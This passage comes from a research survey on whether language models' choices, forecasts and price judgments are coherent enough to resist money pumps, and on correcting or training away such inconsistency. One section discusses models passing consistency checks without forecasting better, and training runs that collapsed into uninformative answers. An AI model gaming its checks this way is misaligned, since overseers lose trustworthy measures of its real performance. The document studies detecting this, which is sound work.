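With more than a few purchases, a researcher also has to combine the indices of many cycles. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example of three purchases that form three cycles, with indices of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.125. The average is 0.192, but it would be 0.225 without the mildest cycle, so adding a small inconsistency to a large one can improve a shopper's average. The efficiency index does not depend on the number of cycles.

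There are quickly too many cycles to list. Twenty-five purchases, the usual number in these experiments, have about 1.2 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Calculating the exact average is NP-hard, although fast methods exist for the largest and smallest values. Kader estimates the average by repeatedly shuffling the purchases and examining a small set of cycles built from each order. On supermarket data from 396 households that broke GARP, the estimates were close to those from counting only cycles of up to four purchases, so that shortcut, which economists already used, seems to lose little accuracy.

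With only two goods, the problem is easier still, because any inconsistent set of purchases contains at least one pair that conflicts directly. A set of 25 purchases has only 300 pairs.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) avoids averaging by calculating the most a trader could earn from the whole set of purchases. This is closer to how the linear program scores forecasts. But it can include alternatives the model couldn't have afforded, so it can penalise a consistent shopper whose income has changed. Someone who buys 1 coffee at 1 dollar and then, after a pay rise, 5 coffees at 2 dollars each satisfies GARP. A trader who could buy and sell at both prices would still make 4 dollars by selling the shopper coffee bought at the other day's price.

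### Budget experiments on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first of these experiments on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In each task the model divided 100 points between two goods. There were four versions of the experiment:

- **Risk:** two accounts, of which only one would pay out
- **Time:** a payment today and another in a month
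- **Sharing:** a payment to the model and one to a stranger
- **Food:** meat and tomatoes

GPT-3.5 made 25 decisions at different prices in each version, and the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample. The table shows average efficiency indices. In the standard format, prices appeared as the number of units one point would buy. The "price per unit" column shows results when prices appeared instead as the number of points one unit cost. In the last column, the model chose from 11 ready-made baskets.

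| Task | People, standard format | GPT-3.5, standard format | GPT-3.5, price per unit | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent in the standard format, but much less so when the same prices were written in inverted form. In the sharing task, it even tended to choose more of whichever good was more expensive, like the shopper with the coffee and tea. People were also less consistent in some of the altered formats, but their scores fell less.

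Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may default to an even split when the format is unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because a shopper who always spends half the money on each good satisfies GARP.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o scored 1.000 for risk and 0.994 for sharing, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000 and 0.999. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.980 and 0.994, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.953 and 0.968. Average scores for people in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing.

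Each model made its 25 decisions in one continuing conversation, so it could see its earlier choices, which makes it easier to be consistent than in separate sessions. Putting all 25 tasks in a single prompt lowered the scores of the two small models but not those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Offering a list of 21 baskets also made the small models less consistent. The researchers didn't test reversed prices, which had strongly affected GPT-3.5, so the newer models may have the same weakness.

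Results on assigned roles conflict. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities, education levels and occupations, and none of these roles significantly changed the efficiency index. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

The difference between the two measures may explain part of this conflict. GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a model can fail it often while its average efficiency index stays close to 1. GPT-3.5 broke GARP in 19 of its 100 sharing runs, yet its average index there was 0.997. A role could therefore cause many small violations without noticeably changing the index.

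### Whether the tests could detect violations

A near-perfect score means little if almost any set of purchases would get one. The usual check is to simulate a shopper that picks a random point on each budget line. With only the two sets of prices in the coffee and tea example, such a shopper would break GARP one time in nine, because each basket would have to fall in the third of its budget line that was affordable on the other day. With the 25 tasks that GPT-3.5 faced, 99.9% of random shoppers broke GARP, so the model's high scores weren't due to a lack of opportunities to fail.

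Random choice is a low standard, though. A model that follows a simple fixed rule, such as splitting the money evenly, gets a perfect score without weighing anything up. Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, and in the standard format it nearly always did. An even split would pass that check too, because half the money buys less of a good when its price rises. But Chen and colleagues' estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 also moved money towards the cheaper good.

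Even animals can do well on such tests. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes worms that choose food as if maximising utility, and stresses that satisfying GARP does not require or demonstrate reasoning.

The models' scores are high compared with people's, but this doesn't show that the models would be equally consistent elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,055 shoppers' supermarket purchases with their decisions in a budget experiment. The two consistency scores were uncorrelated, although scores on different experimental tasks were moderately correlated. A language model's score on two-good tasks could similarly fail to predict its behaviour as a purchasing agent. Andrews suggests testing models with more goods and more budgets, which is easy because models don't get tired.

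### What a model thinks a customer would pay

Developers also build systems that ask a language model to estimate how much things are worth to a user in dollars. For example, a travel assistant might ask the model how much a customer who dislikes long journeys would pay for each available flight, then use the answers to choose one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such answers are consistent with each other.

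They gave six models short descriptions of a customer's preferences, such as "Keeping the trip short is my main priority", and asked two kinds of question in separate sessions:

- **Single items:** what is the most this customer would pay for this flight?
- **Pairs of offers:** given these two flights at these prices, how much would the second price have to change for the customer to be indifferent between them?

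If each flight has a fixed dollar value to the customer, the answers about single flights determine what the answer about the pair should be. Ford and colleagues assume that the customer's benefit from an offer is the item's value minus its price, but make no assumptions about why one flight is worth more than another. They asked each model 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each.

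For each customer description, the researchers then found the item values that best fitted a model's average answers. The table shows the typical gap between those answers and the best fit, in dollars and as a percentage of the listed prices.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
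| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

There were nine customer descriptions, three for each type of purchase. Five of the models had misfits on all nine that were too large to be random variation, and Qwen had such misfits on four. Qwen's misfit on hotels was the largest of all, so its lower count is probably due to its noisier answers, which make an inconsistency harder to establish. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models that forecast stock returns, but its misfits were too large to be random on all nine descriptions, so coherent forecasts don't guarantee coherent prices.

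The hotel results look far worse partly because of the test's design. There were only three hotel rooms, so three adjustable values had to fit each customer's answers to 23 questions. The flight test had 19 adjustable values for 38 questions per customer, which can hide much more inconsistency. Some hotel offers were also strange, such as a half-star room for 1,000 dollars a night.

The models often answered the two kinds of question differently. Depending on the model, between 42% and 88% of comparisons showed a statistically clear gap. In 2% to 13%, the two kinds of question led the model to clearly favour different offers, so a booking assistant would have chosen a different flight, apartment or room depending on how its developer had phrased the question. This could harm a customer even if nobody was trying to exploit the model.

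Some of the gap may be reasonable, because only the question about a pair shows prices, and a high price can suggest that a room is better than its description. Ford and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an item's value doesn't depend on its listed price. They also collected no answers from people, who are known to give inconsistent valuations too, so the study can't show whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

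### Trading against the stated prices

A bettor could turn such a gap into money. Suppose a model says its customer would pay at most 400 dollars for a five-hour flight and 300 dollars for a longer one, so the short flight is worth 100 dollars more. The researcher then offers the short flight at 220 dollars and the long one at 360. The model says that the long flight would have to be 200 dollars cheaper, at 160, for the customer to be indifferent. That makes the short flight worth only 60 dollars more. If the customer already holds a ticket for the short flight, the bettor can make three trades:

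1. The bettor swaps a long-flight ticket and 60 dollars for the customer's short-flight ticket.
2. The bettor buys back the long-flight ticket for 300 dollars.
3. The bettor sells the short-flight ticket to the customer for 400 dollars.

The customer has the original ticket again and is 40 dollars poorer. The profit equals the gap between the two valuations, so the dollar gaps that Ford and colleagues report are the most a bettor could make from one round of these trades. The second trade assumes that the customer would sell a ticket for as little as they would pay for it. People often demand more to give something up, and a model might do the same on their behalf, which would reduce or remove the profit.

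A bettor can also use only questions about pairs, by moving the customer through a series of intermediate offers and then directly back to the start. Ford and colleagues tested this by dividing four large changes, such as a much longer flight, into smaller steps. With two steps, the sum of the step-by-step answers differed from the direct answer by 0.5% to 8.3% of the average price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, the difference was 10.5% to 36.2%, and was largest for GPT-OSS-120B. The difference may grow because a model rounds its answer at every step and the rounding errors add up. Four examples are too few to show that more steps generally help the bettor.

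### Money computed and money taken

In all these experiments, researchers calculated the amounts of money after the models had answered, and no model held a balance and lost it. The same is true of the guaranteed profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated from forecasts.

*Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, a 2025 conference paper by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper, is the work that comes closest to exploiting a model by trading. Andrews reports that it shows models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences to be directly exploitable, by constructing Dutch books and money pumps from them. He gives no amounts won, and constructing a pump doesn't show that a model would accept every trade in it.

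*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) asks a model to choose between units of different resources, two at a time, and checks the choices for cycles. It then tells the model about a cycle and asks whether it would change its preferences to remove it. This paper also does no trading, and uses the money pump only as the reason for studying cycles.

The calculated profit could overstate what a bettor would get, because a model that remembers the earlier trades might notice that it is about to pay for something it used to own. Looking ahead doesn't protect a chooser from the upfront pump, and Gustafsson argues that another defence, sticking to a plan, also has problems. But his argument is about what a rational chooser should do, and a language model might still refuse a suspicious offer.

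An offer to trade is also a new kind of question. The models in Ford and colleagues' study gave different values when asked about one item than when asked about two, so they might give a third set when offered a trade, and those values could be more or less consistent.

A direct experiment would give a model an account and a goal, make each offer in turn, and record the final balance. It would need one version where the model remembers its trades and another where each offer comes in a new session. The same offers should also go to a simulated chooser with consistent preferences, to check that any loss comes from inconsistency and not from bad luck or poor information. Buchanan and Foster point out that in a real case, the person who delegated the decisions to the model would lose the money.

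## Correcting or training away exploitable inconsistency

A developer who finds that a bettor could profit from a model's answers can correct the answers afterwards or train the model to give more consistent ones. Correction is simpler, and any inconsistent set of forecasts can be replaced with a consistent set that scores better whatever happens. Training doesn't guarantee better scores, because a model can become harder to profit from by giving less informative answers.

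### The nearest coherent forecast

Suppose a model gives a party a 95% chance of a landslide but only a 55% chance of winning at all. The nearest coherent forecast, meaning the one with the smallest total squared change, is 75% for both. The table shows each forecast's total squared error, which is twice its Brier score.

| Result | 95% and 55% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Landslide | 0.205 | 0.125 |
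| Narrow win | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Loss | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The corrected forecast does better in every case. We can see why by plotting the two probabilities as a point on a square, with the landslide on the horizontal axis and the win on the vertical axis. The possible results are three corners of the square: (1, 1) for a landslide, (0, 1) for a narrow win and (0, 0) for a loss. Coherent forecasts fill the triangle between those corners. The original forecast lies outside the triangle, and the corrected one is the closest point on its diagonal edge.

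A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the corner for the actual outcome. The line from the original forecast to the corrected one meets the edge at a right angle, and every corner of the triangle is either on that edge or on the opposite side of it from the original forecast. By Pythagoras' theorem, the correction reduces the squared error by at least the squared length of that line, which is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The reduction is exactly 0.08 for a landslide or a loss, and larger for a narrow win.

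Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that this correction works for any incoherent forecast and any proper scoring rule, a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true beliefs. Each rule has its own measure of distance. They also prove that no other forecast beats a coherent one in every outcome. Dragonevskiy extends the squared-error result to partial corrections, such as removing only the inconsistencies that a bettor could find by combining two claims.

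The guarantee doesn't cover every forecast that is nearest by the linear program's measure. The program minimises only the largest change, so if one answer has to move by 20 points, an unrelated answer could also move by 20 points without increasing the largest change. That second move could make the total score worse.

The guarantee also doesn't cover individual questions. If the party wins by a landslide, the correction has lowered a very good forecast of the landslide from 95% to 75%. The total improves only because the other forecast improves by more than this one worsens. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model puts the chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The correction moves both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right before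 the correction and is 5 percentage points too high after it.

Correction can also reduce the number of answers on the right side of 50%. Suppose a model gives a true claim 60% under one wording and 10% under another. Moving both to 35% lowers the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845, but puts both answers below 50%. This may explain why correction without training had mixed results in Dragonevskiy's test, raising accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowering it on pairs of wordings from 50.0% to 46.8%.

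### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its own answers. To answer a question, ArbitrageForecaster:

1. writes one or more logically related questions, such as the negation
2. asks the underlying model for a probability for each question separately
3. finds the consistent prices that a bettor would move the answers to under the logarithmic measure
4. returns the new price for the original question.

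ArbitrageForecaster's corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two answers to get about 55% for the original question, but combines the last two to get about 65% for the first paraphrase. Applying the method again to the corrected forecasts narrows the gap, but each round multiplies the number of model calls. With all ten checks, one round takes 49 calls per question and four rounds take 49⁴, or almost 6 million. The researchers therefore tested only a few checks, using gpt-4o-mini.

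The table shows average logarithmic profits on news questions after four rounds. In the ExpEvidence version, each round adjusted the forecast using a new related question. Lower numbers are better.

| Correction used | Negation | Paraphrase | ExpEvidence | Cond | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
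| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version improved on the checks it was built for. The negation version reduced the profit on negations by almost 90%, but more than doubled it on the Cond check and made the forecasts less accurate. The ExpEvidence version reduced the average profit on all nine other checks, but the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues had expected this version to improve accuracy, because it brings new considerations into each forecast, but they found the evidence unclear. They conclude that correcting forecasts on one check doesn't reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks.

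The guarantee applies to the total score for a whole group of questions, so it is compatible with the worse Brier scores. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question. If gpt-4o-mini forecasts an event better than its negation, mixing the two answers can make the returned answer worse.

### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

The reasoning behind two conflicting answers might show which one to trust more, something arithmetic alone can't do. For each question, Yuan and colleagues had one model write its negation, a set of rival outcomes, and a series of stricter or looser versions. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search for news, forecast each question in the group separately and gave its reasons. The researchers then trained a smaller Qwen model to read all the forecasts and reasons for a group and produce new forecasts.

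The training weighted three goals roughly equally: a good Brier score on the original questions, consistency across each group, and staying close to GPT-5.1's forecasts. The test used 1,587 questions published after the Qwen model's release. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. "Sums" covers negations and rival outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 100%, and "order" covers the stricter and looser versions.

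| Method | Brier score | Violations in sums | Violations in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the consistency goal | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the group consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

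The consistency goal made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on reading the reasons. Averaging ten forecasts was not significantly less accurate than the trained model, although it left far more inconsistency. When simply told to fix the answers, GPT-5.1 produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals (last row).

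### Guaranteed profit as a training penalty

Andrews proposes adding a penalty for exploitability to a model's training. A developer would generate related questions, collect the model's answers and calculate how far they are from coherent. He suggests three penalties:

- for probabilities, the guaranteed profit from the linear program
- for spending, 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index
- for investments that pay out in different circumstances, 1 minus an index he calls E.

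The third penalty tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain all the choices. Suppose a model can buy rain tickets, which pay out if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay out if it doesn't. When rain tickets cost twice as much as dry ones, it buys 4 rain tickets and 3 dry ones. If the model doesn't seek risk, this makes sense only if it believes rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. With a larger budget and the prices reversed, it buys 10 rain tickets and 11 dry ones, which implies it believes dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. No single probability of rain explains both purchases, yet they satisfy GARP because the first budget couldn't have paid for the second basket.

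To calculate E, the researcher counts one payout as larger than another only if it would still be larger when multiplied by a fraction e. E is the largest e at which the inconsistency disappears. Here, 11 stops counting as larger than 10 when e falls to 10/11, so E is about 0.91 and the penalty is 0.09.

A useful training penalty should change gradually with the model's answers, so that small improvements earn a small reward. The three penalties mostly change this way, unlike the money pump index.

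Andrews reports no training experiments and presents the penalties as a supplement to other training signals. Andrews and Sarkar found that their main model became almost coherent when it saw all the questions at once, and they suggest rewarding models for whole groups of answers. The linear program gives an exact score for each group, which may make training less erratic than a score from another model would.

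### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model in his earlier measurements, this way. In four control runs, he trained the model only to answer factual questions correctly. In four other runs, he added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible bettor, who could bet on negations and across the Russian and English formats. He tested all eight trained models on new claims.

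The median profit from negations was 0.331 for the control group and 0.003 with the bettor. But half the runs with the bettor collapsed, and their accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons, such as working out who is tallest, fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that the collapsed models either gave about 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

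The penalty allows both accurate and inaccurate forecasts, as long as they are consistent. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation, the bettor's profit is 0.10. The model can remove this profit by moving to 60% and 40%, to 50% and 50%, or even to 0% and 100% when the claim is true. The factual training was supposed to favour true answers, but it didn't always succeed.

In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added an accuracy term that penalised squared error on the claims the bettor used whenever he knew whether they were true. He also reduced the weight on the bettor's profit to 0.3 and ran the training ten times. The table compares the results.

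| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | – | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Median profit, negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Average profit, transitivity | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
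| Accuracy on chains | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, one narrowly missed it and one clearly got worse. Four further runs with the bettor's weight still at 1 also kept their accuracy, so the lower weight wasn't essential. However, he had also started saving each model every 200 steps and keeping the version with the best combination of accuracy and consistency on separate questions. This could have discarded some models that collapsed late in training, so the accuracy term may not be the only reason the runs stayed stable.

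Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less consistent on both negations and transitivity. Adding the bettor to the training more than reversed the loss of consistency, even on transitivity, which it never bet on.

The method was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The bettor's profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed on factual questions and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Dragonevskiy later tried a lower weight on the bettor and, separately, a higher weight on accuracy. All four of these runs were stable, but two runs per setting are too few to show that the problem is solved.

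### How much the bettor contributed

The accuracy term might have improved consistency without the bettor, because a model that gives true claims 100% and false ones 0% is also consistent. Dragonevskiy checked this by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the accuracy term alone. The median profit from negations fell from 0.282 in the control group to 0.118, and adding the bettor reduced it to 0.0015. Across formats, the accuracy term alone didn't help. The average profit was 0.137, compared with 0.116 in the control group. Adding the bettor cut it to 0.041, so this improvement seems to come from the bettor.

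An average profit of 0.041 means that the prices in the two formats still differed by about 8 percentage points on average. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini showed a similar pattern. Its average cross-format profit fell from 0.125 to 0.061. Its median profit from negations fell almost to zero, but the average was still 0.076. Since the highest possible profit is 0.5, at least about 15% of the negation pairs must still have been inconsistent.

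Dragonevskiy also replaced the perfect bettor with a small neural network that had to learn which bets to make. It chose from four genuine bets and four decoys that can't guarantee a profit, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. Its inputs included the prices and features such as negation words, but not which bets were genuine. By the end it put 75% of its stake on genuine bets, up from about half. The model trained with this bettor was about as consistent as the one trained with the perfect bettor, but its accuracy on chains was only 74%.

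### Other consistency rewards

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should optimise consistency directly, because training usually scores each answer separately and many failures show up only when someone compares answers. Kim and colleagues' work on stable updating is one example, and Andrews cites a 2025 proposal by Lee and colleagues to use consistency as an extra reward for forecasters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found that training on outcomes alone can also reduce some inconsistencies.

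Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, rewarded a model for describing its own behaviour accurately. They first taught it to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For half of the coins, it saw only sequences of flips. It could then produce realistic flips for those 50 coins but couldn't state their chances of heads. The researchers then trained the model on 40 of the 50 with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its stated chance fitted its own flips.

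On ten coins that the researchers left out of this step, the match between the stated chances and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving the average for every coin. The consistency reward worked about as well as training on the true chances for the other 90 coins, which gave a score of 0.62.

This method avoids one cause of Dragonevskiy's collapses, because the reward changed only the chances the model stated. The model's flips still reflected what it had learned about the coins, so it couldn't earn the reward by changing both the flips and the stated chances to match. The method is harder to apply to forecasts, because when two answers conflict, neither is known to be a reliable guide to what the other should be.

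### Telling improvement from gaming

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. Four tests detect different versions of this problem.

Testing a model on checks left out of training shows whether it has learned only the conditions it was penalised for breaking. The negation version of ArbitrageForecaster would fail this test because of its results on Cond. Dragonevskiy's models did better on transitivity, but in his first experiment they were no more consistent on conjunctions than before training. The left-out checks should differ from the training checks in logic as well as subject, because new claims about rivers and mountains don't test whether a model can handle a new kind of inference.

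Testing a model on new wordings can show whether it has only learned to react to a particular phrase, for example by subtracting its usual answer from 100% whenever it sees "it is not the case that". Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5 on that phrase in Russian and tested it on "it is false that". The median profit on the new phrase was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control group, so the model had learned more than a reaction to one phrase. Profit on the training phrase was nearly zero, which suggests that a small part of the improvement depended on the wording. The test used only one new phrase, though, and it was very similar to the training phrase.

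Testing accuracy reveals a model that is confident and consistent but wrong. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, whom no bettor could exploit through logic alone. The test needs questions that the developer didn't use in training and, for forecasts, events whose outcomes are now known.

A measure of informativeness, such as the entropy scale described earlier, shows when a model's forecasts have moved to 50%. This is especially useful for forecasts of distant events, whose accuracy nobody can measure yet. But a high score isn't always good, as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's near-certain answers showed before any of this training. So a developer should also check that the trained model is still more confident about real subjects than about invented ones.

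These tests are most convincing when they aren't used to choose the model. Dragonevskiy selected versions partly by their accuracy on facts and by how much a bettor could profit from their inconsistencies across negations and formats, which makes good results on those measures more likely. He didn't select on transitivity or chains of comparisons, so the results on those tests are stronger evidence.

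If developers keep adjusting their training until a model passes a fixed set of tests, they may also end up training it for those particular tests. Paleka et al. and Andrews both suggest using a second model to find new questions that expose inconsistencies. Dragonevskiy's learned bettor is a small step in that direction, but it chose only among eight prepared bets, and he hasn't yet tested whether it could find profitable bets in ordinary text.

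## Whether ordinary training and trading make models more coherent

Most training rewards correct or useful answers, not consistent ones. It might still make models more coherent, because the true answers to related questions never contradict one another. Coherence might also rise after deployment, if inconsistent models lose money and their owners repair or replace them.

### Training on outcomes alone

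*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* offers a fairly direct test of whether training a model to forecast also makes it more coherent. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to forecast news events and called the result OpenForecaster. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as a person's name, and added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

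For most questions, the model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. A right answer earned 2 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earned −q². If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. The reward therefore encourages true probabilities, which are coherent, but it is calculated separately for each question, without checking whether answers to different questions are consistent.

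The researchers then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. The table shows average logarithmic profits before and after training and the change in the statistical score. Lower values are better.

| Check | Profit before | Profit after | Change in profit | Change in statistical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
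| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| AndOr | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| All checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results support only 15% and 4%.

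Training reduced the profit on nine of the ten checks, which is evidence that coherence can rise without a reward for it. Profit rose only on the simplest check, negation. Before training, it was about what a bettor could make from a model that gave 60% to both an event and its negation. After training, the equivalent probability was closer to 62%.

A forecaster could produce much of this pattern just by lowering all its probabilities. Suppose it gives an event 60%, a paraphrase 50% and the negation 40%. If it halves all three, the gap between the event and its paraphrase shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the event and its negation now add up to 50% instead of 100%. The published averages can't show whether OpenForecaster did this.

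Dragonevskiy's control runs, which trained models only on facts, also made negations less consistent. In his first experiment, the average profit on conjunctions rose too, from 0.070 before training to 0.118 after. With the 7-billion-parameter model, his selection rule kept the untrained version in two of four control runs because training reduced consistency faster than it improved accuracy. His training and OpenForecaster's both scored each answer separately, so a model can improve its answers to the questions it sees without adjusting its answers to their negations to match.

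### Larger and newer models

Results from comparisons between models are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in larger models, and Tak and colleagues found that reasoning helped models satisfy the axioms of expected utility. But Song and colleagues found few violations of transitivity, all in versions of Llama trained to chat or follow instructions, and the near-zero profits against the larger models in Dragonevskiy's study partly reflected overconfidence.

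Newer models aren't reliably more coherent either. All eight Claude and GPT-5.6 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested were more exploitable than the older GPT-OSS-120B. In Wasson and colleagues' study of moral choices, GPT-5.2 did best, and had a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets of choices. Of the eight sets in which any model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time, six were GPT-5.2's. But no model passed any of the study's three tests of transitivity on all 12 sets.

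Developers change the data, size and training method between releases, so these comparisons can't isolate a cause. A better test would be to save copies of one model throughout its training, ask each copy the same questions, and measure confidence as well as profit.

An operator's settings can also make a model look more consistent. Buchanan and Foster show that a model's one-token choices behave exactly like fixed scores with random noise added, and the size of the noise depends on a setting called temperature. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 98.6% of the time at 0.2. Lowering the temperature therefore removes many reversals between sessions without teaching the model anything, but it does not remove any cycle in the scores themselves.

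### When losses would create pressure

Trading losses can make a model more coherent only if someone exploits the inconsistency, the owner traces the loss to it, and somebody then changes the model. The person who loses the money is often the developer's customer, who cannot retrain the model and may not know why the trade went wrong.

The owner also needs to know what kind of loss it was. The table shows four ways a model running a shop could lose money on a lamp.

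| What happens | Cause | Would coherent prices prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model sells the lamp for 20 dollars without knowing that it cost 30 | Ignorance | No |
| A customer invents a hardship story and gets half off | Persuasion | No |
| The model charges 20 dollars when customers would gladly pay 40 | Bad pricing | No |
| The model sells the lamp for 20 dollars in one session and buys it back for 26 in another | Inconsistency | Yes |

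Only the last customer could lock in a profit from the model's own prices alone. The other losses would give the owner reason to provide the model with better information, make it harder to persuade or correct its price list. These fixes may all be more urgent than making the model coherent. Because a deployed agent can lose money in these other ways, a poor trading record alone is not evidence that anyone exploited its inconsistency.

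The pressure to become coherent also depends on who sets the prices, because an inconsistent model can lose much more by quoting its own prices than by trading at coherent market prices. Suppose a prediction market sells tickets that pay 1 dollar if they win, at 55 cents for an event and 45 cents for its negation. A model that gives each a 60% chance, in separate sessions, buys both. It pays 1 dollar and gets 1 dollar back, so it loses only the trading fees. If it had instead offered to buy tickets at its own probabilities, a bettor could have sold it the pair for 1.20 dollars, and it would have lost 20 cents.

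An owner who notices a problem can fine-tune the model to change its preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match preset levels of risk tolerance and found that its choices came close to those levels. Similar training could repair inconsistent choices, but the owner would have to do it deliberately in response to the losses, because the trades alone don't change the model's weights.

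### What a trading fee protects

Fees leave some inconsistencies unprofitable. Let L be the guaranteed profit per unit staked and c the fee per unit staked. A bettor who stakes s units, up to a limit of 1, is sure to keep

s × L − s × c = s(L − c)

If L is greater than c, the bettor stakes the full unit and keeps L − c. Otherwise the best stake is zero. The bettor therefore stops betting once L falls to c, and the model can stay incoherent at that level indefinitely.

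The models that Andrews and Sarkar tested show how much difference a 1% fee would make:

| Model | Average guaranteed profit | After a 1% fee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2% | −0.8%, so no bet |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 19.9% | 18.9% |

Because the bettor chooses when to trade, they could profit on a few days even if the average profit is below the fee. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the profit reached 1% on only six of the 100 stock-days, so a bettor paying a 1% fee would skip at least 94 of them. This is only an illustration, since nobody could trade on the forecasts.

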